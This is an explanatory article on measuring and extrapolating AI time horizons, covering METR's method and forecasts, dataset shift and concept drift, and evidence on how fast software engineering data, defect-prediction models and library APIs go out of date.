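# Which task domains are stable enough to extrapolate AI time-horizon trends

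## Time horizons and how they are extrapolated

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025 and keeps a public chart of it. On METR's tasks, which are nearly all software tasks, the time horizon of the best systems has grown exponentially since 2019. Forecasters extend that growth to estimate when AI will manage work that takes people weeks or months.

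Extrapolating a time-horizon trend means assuming that the tasks stay comparable, the human completion times assigned to them stay accurate, correct answers stay correct, and growth continues at the same rate. Software engineering, clinical diagnosis and legal research differ in how well they meet these conditions, so a trend that is usable in one domain may be useless in another.

### Measuring a time horizon

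To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Like a new hire or a freelancer, they know the field but not the particular code or problem. METR defines a task's human time as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. One very slow attempt distorts this average less than it would the ordinary mean. When a task has no reliable timing, METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

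A task, in this sense, is one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. (By the same rule, a doctor's day of twenty consultations would be twenty short tasks.)

An AI system then attempts each of the same tasks several times. The model runs inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. An automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure. The calculation does not include how long the system takes. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the system runs unattended for two hours.

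The last step is to fit a curve that links success to human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve as

log-odds of success = α − β log2(human time)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so they equal zero when success and failure are equally likely. With human time in minutes, α is the log-odds on a one-minute task, since log2(1) is zero. The success-length slope β is how much the log-odds fall each time human time doubles. Logistic regression finds the α and β under which the observed successes and failures are most probable. The time horizon H is the human time at which the log-odds are zero, so log2(H) = α/β and H = 2^(α/β).

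Suppose the fit for some system gives α = 3 and β = 0.6. Then α/β is 5, and the time horizon is 2^5 = 32 minutes. The same two numbers give the chance of success at any other length:

| Human time | log2(minutes) | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 8 minutes | 3 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 7 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 512 minutes | 9 | −2.4 | 8% |

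The curve also gives horizons for higher success rates. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of about 1.39, which this system reaches on tasks of roughly six and a half minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

A time horizon H is informative only where the slope β is reasonably steep. A system with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 also has a time horizon of 32 minutes, but it completes 62% of one-minute tasks and 40% of tasks that take a person eight and a half hours, so knowing a task's length hardly helps to predict the outcome. The estimated horizon is also very sensitive to errors in α. Overestimating α by 0.3 would raise this system's horizon from 32 minutes to more than four hours, whereas with β at 0.6 the same error would raise a 32-minute horizon only to 45 minutes.

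The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon describes a collection of tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A different collection of tasks of the same lengths could give a different time horizon.

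### The 2025 study

METR's first results came from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 software and research tasks from three sets:

- HCAST supplied 97 varied software tasks, with human times from one minute to 30 hours.
- RE-Bench supplied seven hard problems in machine learning research engineering, each rated at eight hours.
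- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 single-step tasks of one to 30 seconds. The team wrote these so that it could also measure models from before 2023, which fail at nearly everything longer.

One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 by writing custom code for graphics processors.

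The study used more than 800 timed human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, and the researchers had to estimate the human time for 21 tasks. They ran 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025, about eight times per task. Where a task gave a graded score, they converted it to pass or fail at a threshold meant to represent human performance.

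GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, which the team added in a revision of the paper, had a time horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date and got a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

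Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates each system's horizon without using its release date, so the exponential trend is an observation rather than a product of the method. No theory so far requires the trend to continue.

Estimates of the growth rate are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor and the doubling time would not change. Human times depend heavily on who does the work. On a small set of METR's coding issues, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. An error as large as the usual spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed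 human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The reanalysis did not cover the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. In that case, the error would vary with task length, which could also change the doubling time.

### From past growth to a forecast

If the time horizon is H0 today and doubles every d months, then after t years it will be

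H(t) = H0 × 2^(12t/d)

The exponent is the number of doublings in t years. Suppose the time horizon in November 2026 is 27 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will double 3.3 times in a year and reach about 270 hours in November 2027. If it doubles every seven months, as in the 2025 study, it will double 1.7 times and reach about 90 hours. After two years the forecasts are roughly 2,700 and 290 hours, so the ratio between them has grown from about three to more than nine.

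An error in H0, by contrast, multiplies the forecast by the same factor at every date, which shifts the whole curve earlier or later. The 2.3-fold error from the reanalysis equals 1.2 doublings, so it moves the date at which AI reaches any given length by about four months if d is 3.6 months, or about eight if d is seven months. For a forecast more than a year or two out, the doubling time matters most.

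Kwa and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate when AI would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, on software tasks. Their central estimate was mid-2029, or earlier if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. Starting from the illustrative 27 hours, the formula gives about September 2027 if the doubling time is 3.6 months and about mid-2028 if it is seven months, a difference of about nine months.

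Even a forecast over less than a year can be wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, gives an example. Early in 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. That growth rate was too slow, and the researcher soon found the resulting forecasts much too conservative.

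The formula also extends the curve beyond the tasks used to fit it. HCAST's longest tasks take 30 hours, and METR warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the relationship between human time and difficulty to stay the same for longer tasks. It already changes within the measured range. In METR's data, difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, so going from three minutes to 30 was a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling of the time horizon in 2028 might be a large advance or a small one, depending on the tasks METR has by then.

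The doubling time d can also change. Kwa and colleagues expected that training models specifically to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, would probably shorten it, while limits on the growth of computing power could lengthen it. They said most of their uncertainty came from such changes and from whether the tasks resemble real work, neither of which their published error bars included.

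### Why the domain matters

People often read the chart as describing AI in general. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) summarized the finding as AI "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. Transformer's critical essay *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople sharing the chart and suggesting, sometimes implicitly, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

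METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. When it later measured other domains, it found similar exponential growth from very different levels.

Software might also be unusual because it suits reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for each correct result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up on three measures of progress, concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately targeted both fields, and a computer can easily check answers in both. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where checking is slow or needs an expert, as is often the case in medicine and law,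 and Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may not extend to such work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the chart misleads even about computer research. He compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with an 80%-reliability time horizon for the best models. He puts that horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI. The exact ratio deserves little weight because the 26.7 hours is reconstructed from a separate index of AI capability, not measured by METR. The two horizons could also differ in level but grow equally fast. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, those with more of the complications of real work, but improved on them at a similar pace. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June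 and October than forecast. That record covers only four months, but it is based on real work, unlike METR's.

A forecast for clinical diagnosis or legal research therefore needs a time horizon and a doubling time from that field, or else a good argument for borrowing them from software. Data of this kind are scarce outside software. Much of the evidence on how quickly a field's data go out of date comes instead from systems that sort cases into categories or search through documents, and it uses other scores:

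- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient who has the disease, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- **Macro-F1** averages over all categories, rare ones counting as much as common ones, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model finds most of the items in a category and seldom puts other items there.
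- **Mean reciprocal rank** averages, over many searches, one divided by the position of the first correct result, so that a correct result in first place counts 1 and one in fourth place counts 0.25.

None of the three takes into account how long people take to complete a task. A series of AUROC figures can show that a model is getting worse as its data age, but no formula converts those figures into a time horizon.

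## Stationarity, dataset shift and concept drift

A process is stationary if its statistical properties, such as its average and variability, do not change with time. In an example from OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a textbook chapter on forecasting, Google's share price in 2015 was not stationary, because its level shifted over the year, but the daily changes in the price were stationary. Forecasters often model the changes in a series instead of the series itself for this reason. According to Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing*, most statistical forecasting methods assume that some mathematical transformation will make a series roughly stationary.

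A time horizon that doubles every few months is not stationary. Its level rises, and each step up is larger than the last. Taking logarithms evens out the steps, and taking differences removes the upward trend:

log2 H(t) − log2 H(t−1) = c + ε(t)

Here t counts months, c is the average number of doublings per month, and ε(t) is a random deviation that averages zero. For a doubling time of seven months, c is 1/7. An extrapolation needs c and the typical size of the deviations to stay the same, but the horizon itself can keep growing.

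In this equation every jump is permanent, so a forecast starts from the newest horizon. But horizons may instead fluctuate around the straight line that Kwa and colleagues fitted to the logarithms, in which case a model above the line has only a temporary lead. OpenAI's o3 was further above the line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). That could have been a temporary lead, a permanent jump or the start of faster growth. If a model is one doubling above the line, a temporary lead leaves the forecast unchanged, a permanent jump raises it by one doubling at every later date, and faster growth raises it by more each year.

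### What has to stay the same

All of this assumes that H measures the same thing at every date. A time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it, so horizons measured on two different collections of tasks are different quantities, even if both are in hours.

The set of tasks changes whenever a benchmark's makers add or remove some, as METR did in going from the 170 tasks in its 2025 study to the 228 that Nguyen and Fithian analysed. Human completion times can change because people get better tools or because the benchmark's makers hire different people. The answer key can go out of date. The link between a task's length and its difficulty for AI can also change, so that a two-hour task becomes harder for AI without taking people any longer.

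Small inconsistencies in method can look like progress. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that averaging human times with the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would lengthen them by about 25%. Either mean is defensible, but a chart that switched from the geometric to the ordinary mean halfway would show about a third of a doubling that never happened. METR therefore considers consistency more important than which mean is used.

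The growth rate c could fall even if the tasks, human times and answer key never changed, for example because AI companies ran short of computing power. It could also stay steady in a field where every benchmark is obsolete within a year, but nobody would be able to see that.

### Kinds of dataset shift

The vocabulary for changes in data comes mostly from research on classifiers, models that assign each case to a category. Write X for the input, such as a patient's symptoms, and Y for the right category, such as the disease. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference in the joint distribution of the two:

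P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_later(X, Y)

The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of input and category. It can be split up in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of a category given the input, and P(X|Y) is the probability of an input given the category. The types of shift differ in which factor changes:

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. The mix of cases is different, but the same case still has the same answer.
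- In prior probability shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. Some categories become more common, but the cases within each category look as they did before.
- In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes. The same input now has a different right answer.

Each type can occur in all three domains, as these invented examples illustrate:

| Domain | Covariate shift | Prior probability shift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
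| Code | A bug detector built on Python programs receives more and more Rust | A larger share of submitted code has security flaws, of the same sorts as before | A library drops a function, so code that used to work now fails |
| Medicine | A clinic's patients get older, but the risk at each age stays the same | An epidemic raises the share of patients with influenza, whose symptoms are unchanged | A guideline lowers the threshold for high blood pressure, so a reading that was normal is now high |
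| Law | More of a court's cases concern online sales, under unchanged law | More claimants with losing cases settle early, so claimants win a larger share of judgments | A higher court overrules a precedent, so the same facts lead to the opposite result |

Moreno-Torres and colleagues call a change in P(Y|X) "concept shift", while *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution. The narrower definition is more useful for judging benchmarks, because only a change in P(Y|X) can make a correct answer key wrong.

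Moreno-Torres and colleagues also tie the types to cause and effect. They apply the term "covariate shift" only where the input causes the category, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and "prior probability shift" only where the category causes the input, as when a disease causes symptoms. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) questions the value of this restriction because many real problems mix the two directions. In diagnosis, for example, a doctor asks about both smoking, which helps to cause lung cancer, and coughing, which is one of its effects.

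The types also overlap. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that when P(Y) changes, P(Y|X) may change too, even if P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose 80% of influenza patients have a fever, against 10% of other patients. When 10% of all patients have influenza, the chance that a feverish patient has it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. In an epidemic, when 30% have it, the chance is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. The best guess for a feverish patient therefore changes from "not influenza" to "influenza", although the disease is the same. An answer key based on laboratory tests would be right in both periods, but one based on the diagnosis experts thought most likely would need updating for feverish patients.

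Researchers disagree about how often several factors change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought this was rare and considered the problem impossible to solve at the time. *Learning under Concept Drift* describes P(X) and P(Y|X) changing together in many real applications. Law seems closer to the second view, since a new statute changes both the outcome of existing disputes and which disputes people bring.

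None of these definitions includes human time, because classifiers do not use it. If people became twice as fast at every task in a benchmark and its makers timed them again, every AI system's time horizon would halve, without any dataset shift or change in the AI systems.

### Sudden and gradual change

A shift can happen overnight or over many years. *CaDrift* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial drifting data, calls a change abrupt if it happens in a single step, gradual if the old and new patterns coexist for a time, and incremental if the data change slightly at every step. A court ruling that takes effect the same day is abrupt. The adoption of a new guideline is gradual if some hospitals follow it years before others, and the ageing of a population is incremental. Some changes recur, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives seasonal changes as an example.

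Abrupt changes are easier for a forecaster to handle than incremental ones. If a ruling invalidates 50 answers in a legal benchmark in March, the maintainers can correct the answer key, rerun the older AI systems and join the two parts of the series. Incremental change has no single date at which to make such a correction, and if tasks become slightly harder every month, the chart looks the same as it would if AI were improving more slowly.

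*Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the term "concept drift" for changes that nobody could foresee. A statute with a published starting date causes no drift by that definition, and a benchmark's maintainers could write the new answers before the statute takes effect.

### Two measures of lost performance

Studies of ageing data usually train a model on old data and test it on newer data. They then compare its score with one of two others, and the results can differ greatly. Write S(a, b) for the score of a model trained on data from year a and tested on data from year b. Suppose that the scores are AUROCs and that

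- S(2020, 2020) = 0.85
- S(2020, 2024) = 0.75
- S(2024, 2024) = 0.78

The old model has fallen by 0.10 from its own earlier score, S(2020, 2020) − S(2020, 2024). Its staleness, the gap to a similar model trained on current data, is S(2024, 2024) − S(2020, 2024), or only 0.03. The remaining 0.07 is the difference between S(2020, 2020) and S(2024, 2024). Even an up-to-date model scores 0.07 lower in 2024 than its predecessor did in 2020, because the later test is harder. In general,

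fall from own earlier score = staleness + increase in the difficulty of the test

In this example, someone who attributed the whole fall to old data would overstate the benefit of retraining more than threefold. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the old model scored 0.80 in both years and a new one scored 0.86 in 2024, the old model's unchanged score would hide a 0.06 loss from old data, because the 2024 test was easier.

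To measure staleness properly, the comparison needs older and newer models with the same design and similar amounts of training data. Otherwise the newer model may score higher just because it had more examples. Researchers also have to separate training and test cases by date. Many studies instead split cases from all years at random, so the model trains on cases from the same period as the test cases. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) cites recent work arguing that random splits can conceal concept drift in this way.

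### Whether fast ageing rules out extrapolation

It is tempting to reason that if a domain's data age quickly, nobody can extrapolate its time-horizon trend. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Models trained on old data from the domain do much worse on current data than similar models trained on current data.
2. Therefore the domain's cases, or the right answers to them, change quickly.
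3. Therefore a benchmark for the domain measures something different each year.
4. A trend in such a benchmark mixes the progress of AI with changes in the domain.
5. Therefore nobody can extrapolate the trend.

Whether the first step is true has to be measured, and the answer varies by domain. If it is true, and the models really are similar, the second step follows. The third does not, because a benchmark can stay the same when its domain changes. A frozen benchmark has fixed tasks, human times and answer key. A coding task packaged with the 2023 versions of its software libraries will have the same solution in 2030, and a question about the law as it stood on 1 January 2024 will always have the same answer.

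However, freezing the answer key works only if the task makes its date clear. Suppose a legal benchmark includes a question about how long a tenant has to appeal, and parliament later changes the period. A newer AI system may give the current period and be marked wrong under the frozen key, so the benchmark would understate progress.

The first step also concerns a fixed model in a changing domain, whereas a time-horizon chart compares successive AI models, each usually trained on newer data than the last. Staleness is the gap between S(2024, 2024) and S(2020, 2024). A chart with regularly updated tasks follows something closer to S(2020, 2020), S(2021, 2021), S(2022, 2022) and so on. New models are a little out of date on release because their training data end some months earlier. But if that delay and the domain's rate of change are both steady, each model loses about as much as the one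 before, so every horizon is somewhat too short but the doubling time is unaffected.

Newer training data do not remove the other part of the loss, which comes from the test becoming harder. A benchmark whose makers regularly replace its tasks can become harder or easier for every model at once. A study that measures only staleness gives the wrong number for such a benchmark, because the forecaster needs to know how much harder the new tasks are for models with current training.

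A frozen benchmark avoids that problem, but its tasks gradually stop resembling current work. A set of programming tasks from 2024 will still measure, in 2030, how well AI does 2024 programming, but by then programmers may use other tools and leave most such tasks to AI. The trend could be regular and the forecast correct, yet an employer would learn little about the work programmers still did.

In *Projection and Projectability*, Corfield treats dataset shift as a case of the problem of induction, which asks what justifies expecting a correlation found at one time and place to hold at another. A long, steady record on a frozen benchmark is good evidence about future scores on that benchmark, but applying the forecast to current work also requires evidence that current tasks are about as hard for AI as the old ones that took people equally long. That evidence is mostly missing even for software.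 In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real ones, but does not estimate the size of the gap or establish whether it is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. The forecast would get worse every year only if the growth rates differ.

The five-step argument therefore fails as it stands, but a weaker conclusion holds. The faster a domain's data age, the sooner a frozen benchmark stops resembling current work, and the more closely anyone refreshing it has to check the difficulty of new tasks. Whether the change spoils a forecast depends on its size relative to the growth of the time horizon.

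### How far drift moves a time horizon

The success curve gives the size of the error. Suppose current tasks are harder for AI than the benchmark's tasks of the same human time, so that the log-odds of success are lower by δ at every length. The curve for current tasks is then

log-odds of success = α − δ − β log2(human time)

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the new horizon H′:

log2(H′) = (α − δ)/β = log2(H) − δ/β

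The horizon on current tasks is δ/β doublings shorter than on the benchmark, so H′ = H × 2^(−δ/β). If current tasks are easier, δ is negative and the horizon is longer.

For example, suppose success on tasks of a given length falls from 60% to 55%. The log-odds fall from ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405 to ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.201, so δ is 0.205. METR reports an average slope, β, of 0.6 on its original suite. The four- to sixfold gap between 50% and 80% horizons on the same tasks supports that figure, since it implies a β between about 0.54 and 0.69. With β at 0.6, the horizon shrinks by 0.205/0.6 = 0.34 doublings, or 21%.

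Since AI gains one doubling every d months, a loss of 0.34 doublings delays a forecast by 0.34 × d. The table gives the delay for this and some larger falls in success, with β at 0.6:

| Fall in success | δ | Doublings lost | Delay if d is 3.6 months | Delay if d is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 55% | 0.205 | 0.34 | 1.2 months | 2.4 months |
| 70% to 60% | 0.442 | 0.74 | 2.7 months | 5.2 months |
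| 80% to 70% | 0.539 | 0.90 | 3.2 months | 6.3 months |
| 95% to 90% | 0.747 | 1.25 | 4.5 months | 8.7 months |

A fall in success rate from 95% to 90% is much worse than one from 60% to 55%, though both are five percentage points, because the first doubles the number of failures. Studies that report drift in percentage points can therefore be misleading unless they also give the starting level.

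These delays are short because the horizon grows so fast. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) argues for a much larger error, that METR's horizons at 80% reliability are about ten times too long, but finds that correcting it moves forecast dates by about a year at most. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months if the doubling time d is 3.6 months and nearly two years if d is seven months.

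Drift that continues year after year is more serious because it changes the growth rate. Suppose success at a given length falls from 60% to 55% in the first year and the log-odds then keep falling by 0.205 a year. The horizon on current work would gain 0.34 fewer doublings each year than on a frozen benchmark. A frozen-benchmark doubling time of 3.6 months, or 3.3 doublings a year, would become 4.0 months on current work, and one of 7 months would become 8.7. Where AI improves slowly, the same drift could offset most of the progress. METR estimated that Tesla's self-driving system gained only about 0.6 doublings a year. If β were 0.6 there too, the drift would lengthen the doubling time from 20 months to almost four years.

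The result also depends on β, which is an estimate. METR (2026) found that a feature of its original fitting method had made the curves slightly too shallow. With a steeper slope, the losses above would be a little smaller. In a domain where β was only 0.25, the level below which METR considers the link between task length and success too weak, a fall from 60% to 55% would shorten the horizon by 0.82 doublings, compared with 0.34 when β is 0.6. The slope can also vary within a domain. In the nearly flat stretch of METR's data, a small change in difficulty would move a ten-minute horizon much further than the formula gives with β at 0.6.

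Finally, the formula assumes that tasks of every length become harder by the same δ. But δ may well be larger for long tasks, because they depend on more software, test results or legal authorities. The slope β would then become steeper, and the horizons of the most capable systems would shrink most. For example, with β at 0.6, systems with α = 3 and α = 6 have horizons of 32 minutes and about 17 hours, five doublings apart. If β rises to 0.7 and α stays the same, the horizons fall to about 20 minutes and 6.3 hours, only 4.3 doublings apart. Even a one-time change of this kind would therefore make progress between the two systems look slower.

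## How quickly software engineering data become outdated

Most measurements of how quickly software data become outdated come from defect prediction, which tries to identify the files or code changes likely to contain bugs so that developers can test those first. It uses small statistical models that learn how past bugs relate to counts, such as how many lines a change adds or how many people have edited a file. These models become less accurate when a project's working habits change. That is only indirect evidence about AI systems that write code, for which the main risk is that software libraries change after training.

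### Defect prediction

In *Time variance and defect prediction in software projects*, Ekanayake, Tappolet and colleagues (2012) followed four open-source projects (Eclipse, Netbeans, Mozilla and Open Office) from 2001 to 2007 or 2008. For each month, they trained a separate model on every earlier two-month window to predict which files would have bugs. They counted an AUROC of 0.65 as good enough, roughly the low end of the best scores an established method reached on Eclipse.

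Predictions stayed good for long periods and then became unreliable. One stable period in Eclipse lasted from April 2002 to July 2003, and those in Netbeans also lasted about a year. Mozilla had a stable period from May 2001 to November 2004, during which a model trained on data more than three years old could still score about 0.7. With data from further back, scores tended to drop towards 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing.

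New developers seem to explain part of this. In Eclipse, having ten more developers in the predicted month than in the training window was associated with an AUROC 0.065 lower, though the effect in the other projects was only about a tenth as large. Changes in staffing and in the amount of bug-fixing often came just before a breakdown, but they also occurred when none followed. A single yearly rate of ageing would describe these data poorly, because they lose little predictive value for one to three years and then lose a lot.

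McIntosh and Kamei (2018), in *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, studied individual code changes instead of files. They used 37,524 changes to two fast-moving projects, Qt and OpenStack, and found that models for predicting which changes would introduce bugs were considerably less accurate a year after training. They advised developers to retrain their models on data from the last three months.

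Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2020), in *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, repeated the OpenStack half of that study and found that models trained on a single quarter had lost 3 to 34 points of AUROC after a year, where a point is 0.01. They also classified the 1,880 bug reports behind the data by hand. Of these, 548 did not describe bugs, and another 212 described bugs with an outside cause, such as a change in an external library. The original method had attributed them to earlier OpenStack changes. With the 212 outside bugs removed, the loss after a year was 8 to 19 points, so some of the apparent instability came from wrong labels.

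Even 8 to 19 points overstates the cost of old data, because the starting point is the model's score on the quarter it was trained on. The model from the first quarter scored 0.86 on that quarter, 0.68 on the next and 0.67 a year later. Nearly all of the loss came at the first step, probably because the model had fitted its own training cases too closely. The scores that Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues published for every pair of quarters make it possible to calculate something close to staleness, by comparing an older and a newer model on the same quarter:

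| Test quarter | AUROC, trained on the previous quarter | AUROC, trained on the quarter a year before | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 6th | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 7th | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 8th | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| 9th | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.02 |

Another nine months of age cost between 2 and 11 points, and only 2 in each of the last three quarters.

The loss may also occur only in projects that change fast. In *Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?*, Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues (2021) got the same result as McIntosh and Kamei on the original data. But the age of the training data made no clear difference when they studied 218,000 changes from four slower-moving projects (Mozilla, the database PostgreSQL and two parts of Eclipse). They had used a different type of model, but reached the same conclusion when they reran the analysis with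 the original type. In all four projects, training on the whole history gave slightly better scores than training on the latest six months (0.82 against 0.80 for Mozilla).

Two studies got opposite results for Eclipse. Ekanayake and colleagues predicted buggy files from two months of data, while Jahanshahi and colleagues predicted buggy changes from six months or more. The measured rate of ageing seems to depend on the prediction task and the amount of data as well as the project.

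*Method-Level Bug Prediction* (Chowdhury, Uddin and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger fall, but little of it can be attributed to age. The paper examines models that predict bugs in individual methods, the named blocks of code in a Java program. Earlier researchers had tested such models on random splits instead of separating the data by date. On a public dataset of 15 projects, random splits gave a precision (the share of flagged methods that really had bugs) of 0.58 to 0.65. When the models trained only on other projects, precision was at most about 0.37 in 80% of the projects. Training on the first half of a project's life and testing on the second half gave similarly poor results. On a second dataset of 23 projects, precision fell from 0.66 or more to about 0.13 or less in most projects when the models trained only on other projects.

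These falls mainly show how misleading the random splits were. Code from an unfamiliar project is hard to judge whatever its date, and the tests did not compare older with newer training data. Separately from these tests, Chowdhury and colleagues studied 774,051 Java methods from 49 projects. They found that the number of bug fixes a method needs falls roughly in inverse proportion to its age, although its complexity hardly changes. A model that takes a method's age as an input could allow for this without retraining, so change this regular does not prevent forecasting.

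### Libraries that change after training

A language model learns to program from code written before its training cutoff. Most of that code calls libraries, which are ready-made components that other people maintain. A library's functions and the rules for calling them make up its API (application programming interface). Before maintainers remove a function, they usually mark it as deprecated, which means that it still works but new code should avoid it. Once they remove it, programs that call it fail. This is concept drift in the narrow sense, because the same request now has a different right answer.

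Models' knowledge of software libraries does become outdated. *When LLMs Lag Behind* describes an earlier study of eight Python libraries in which 25% to 38% of API usage was deprecated. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) identifies the age of the training data as the main cause of such errors. The earlier study's tasks involved deprecated functions, so the rate is presumably lower in ordinary programming.

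Other benchmarks specify a library version and test whether models can write code that works with it. According to *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), leading models succeeded on only 48% to 51% of such tasks in GitChameleon 2.0, a Python benchmark from 2025. GPT-4o solved 39.9% of 116 Python problems of the same kind, with ten attempts at each.

Those scores are weak evidence of how quickly software engineering data become outdated, because a model can also fail when it lacks information about older library versions. One example in *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) asks for a Bessel function, a standard function in physics, in an old version of the PyTorch library. Newer versions provide it in a dedicated module, but in the old version a programmer has to take it from another library. A commercial coding assistant got this wrong even though it could search the web. VersionExec, a benchmark introduced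 in *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026), also tests older versions. It uses tasks written for newer libraries, focuses on functions that behave differently or disappear when the library is downgraded, and requires the generated code to run under the chosen version.

UpdatedAPI, a benchmark from *Generative Compilation* (2026), comes closer to measuring drift after training. It draws on the 100 most downloaded Rust libraries that had released a significant new version in the six months before it was built, keeping only those whose public API had changed. The benchmark consists of 30 small programs that need the changed functions. In each program, the model has to write the missing functions, about six on average, and tests check the result. All the relevant API changes came after the models' training data ended.

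Every UpdatedAPI task depends on a recent change, but most programming tasks do not, so the effect on a time horizon depends on how common tasks of this kind are. Suppose 5% of tasks depend on a change made after training, and success on these falls from 60% to 20%. Overall success then falls from 60% to 58%. With the success-length slope β at 0.6, that shortens the time horizon by 0.14 doublings, a delay of about two weeks if the doubling time is 3.6 months. If half of all tasks depended on such changes, overall success would fall to 40% and the time horizon would shorten by 1.35 doublings, a delay of nearly five months.

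Training on newer data does not fully solve the problem. *RustEvo^2* (2025) found that models often write Rust in older ways even when the newer function was available before their training data ended. Older patterns appear more often in the training data, so a new function may need years of use before models use it by default. In one case, a model used a newer function correctly, but only after the prompt described it.

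AI agents can partly make up for outdated training data by reading documentation. *When LLMs Lag Behind* cites a study in which retrieved documentation improved success on unfamiliar Rust functions by up to 13.5%. However, models do not always follow the documentation they retrieve. An agent that runs its own code also sees an error message when a function no longer exists, and it can inspect the installed library. Deprecated functions that still work are harder to notice because they don't make the code fail.

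### Tests that keep their verdict

Coding benchmarks usually grade a submitted program by running tests that check what it does. The result also depends on the libraries, the language version and the operating system. Benchmark makers can store everything except the submission in a container, a package that recreates the same environment on another computer. The same program should then keep getting the same result, unless the tests depend on something outside the container, such as the date or a live website.

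Experience with SWE-bench, a set of real issues from 12 Python projects, offers modest evidence that software engineering data can remain usable. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) reports few problems with library versions in the benchmark's ready-made containers. A tool that records which lines the tests execute failed on fewer than 1% of samples.

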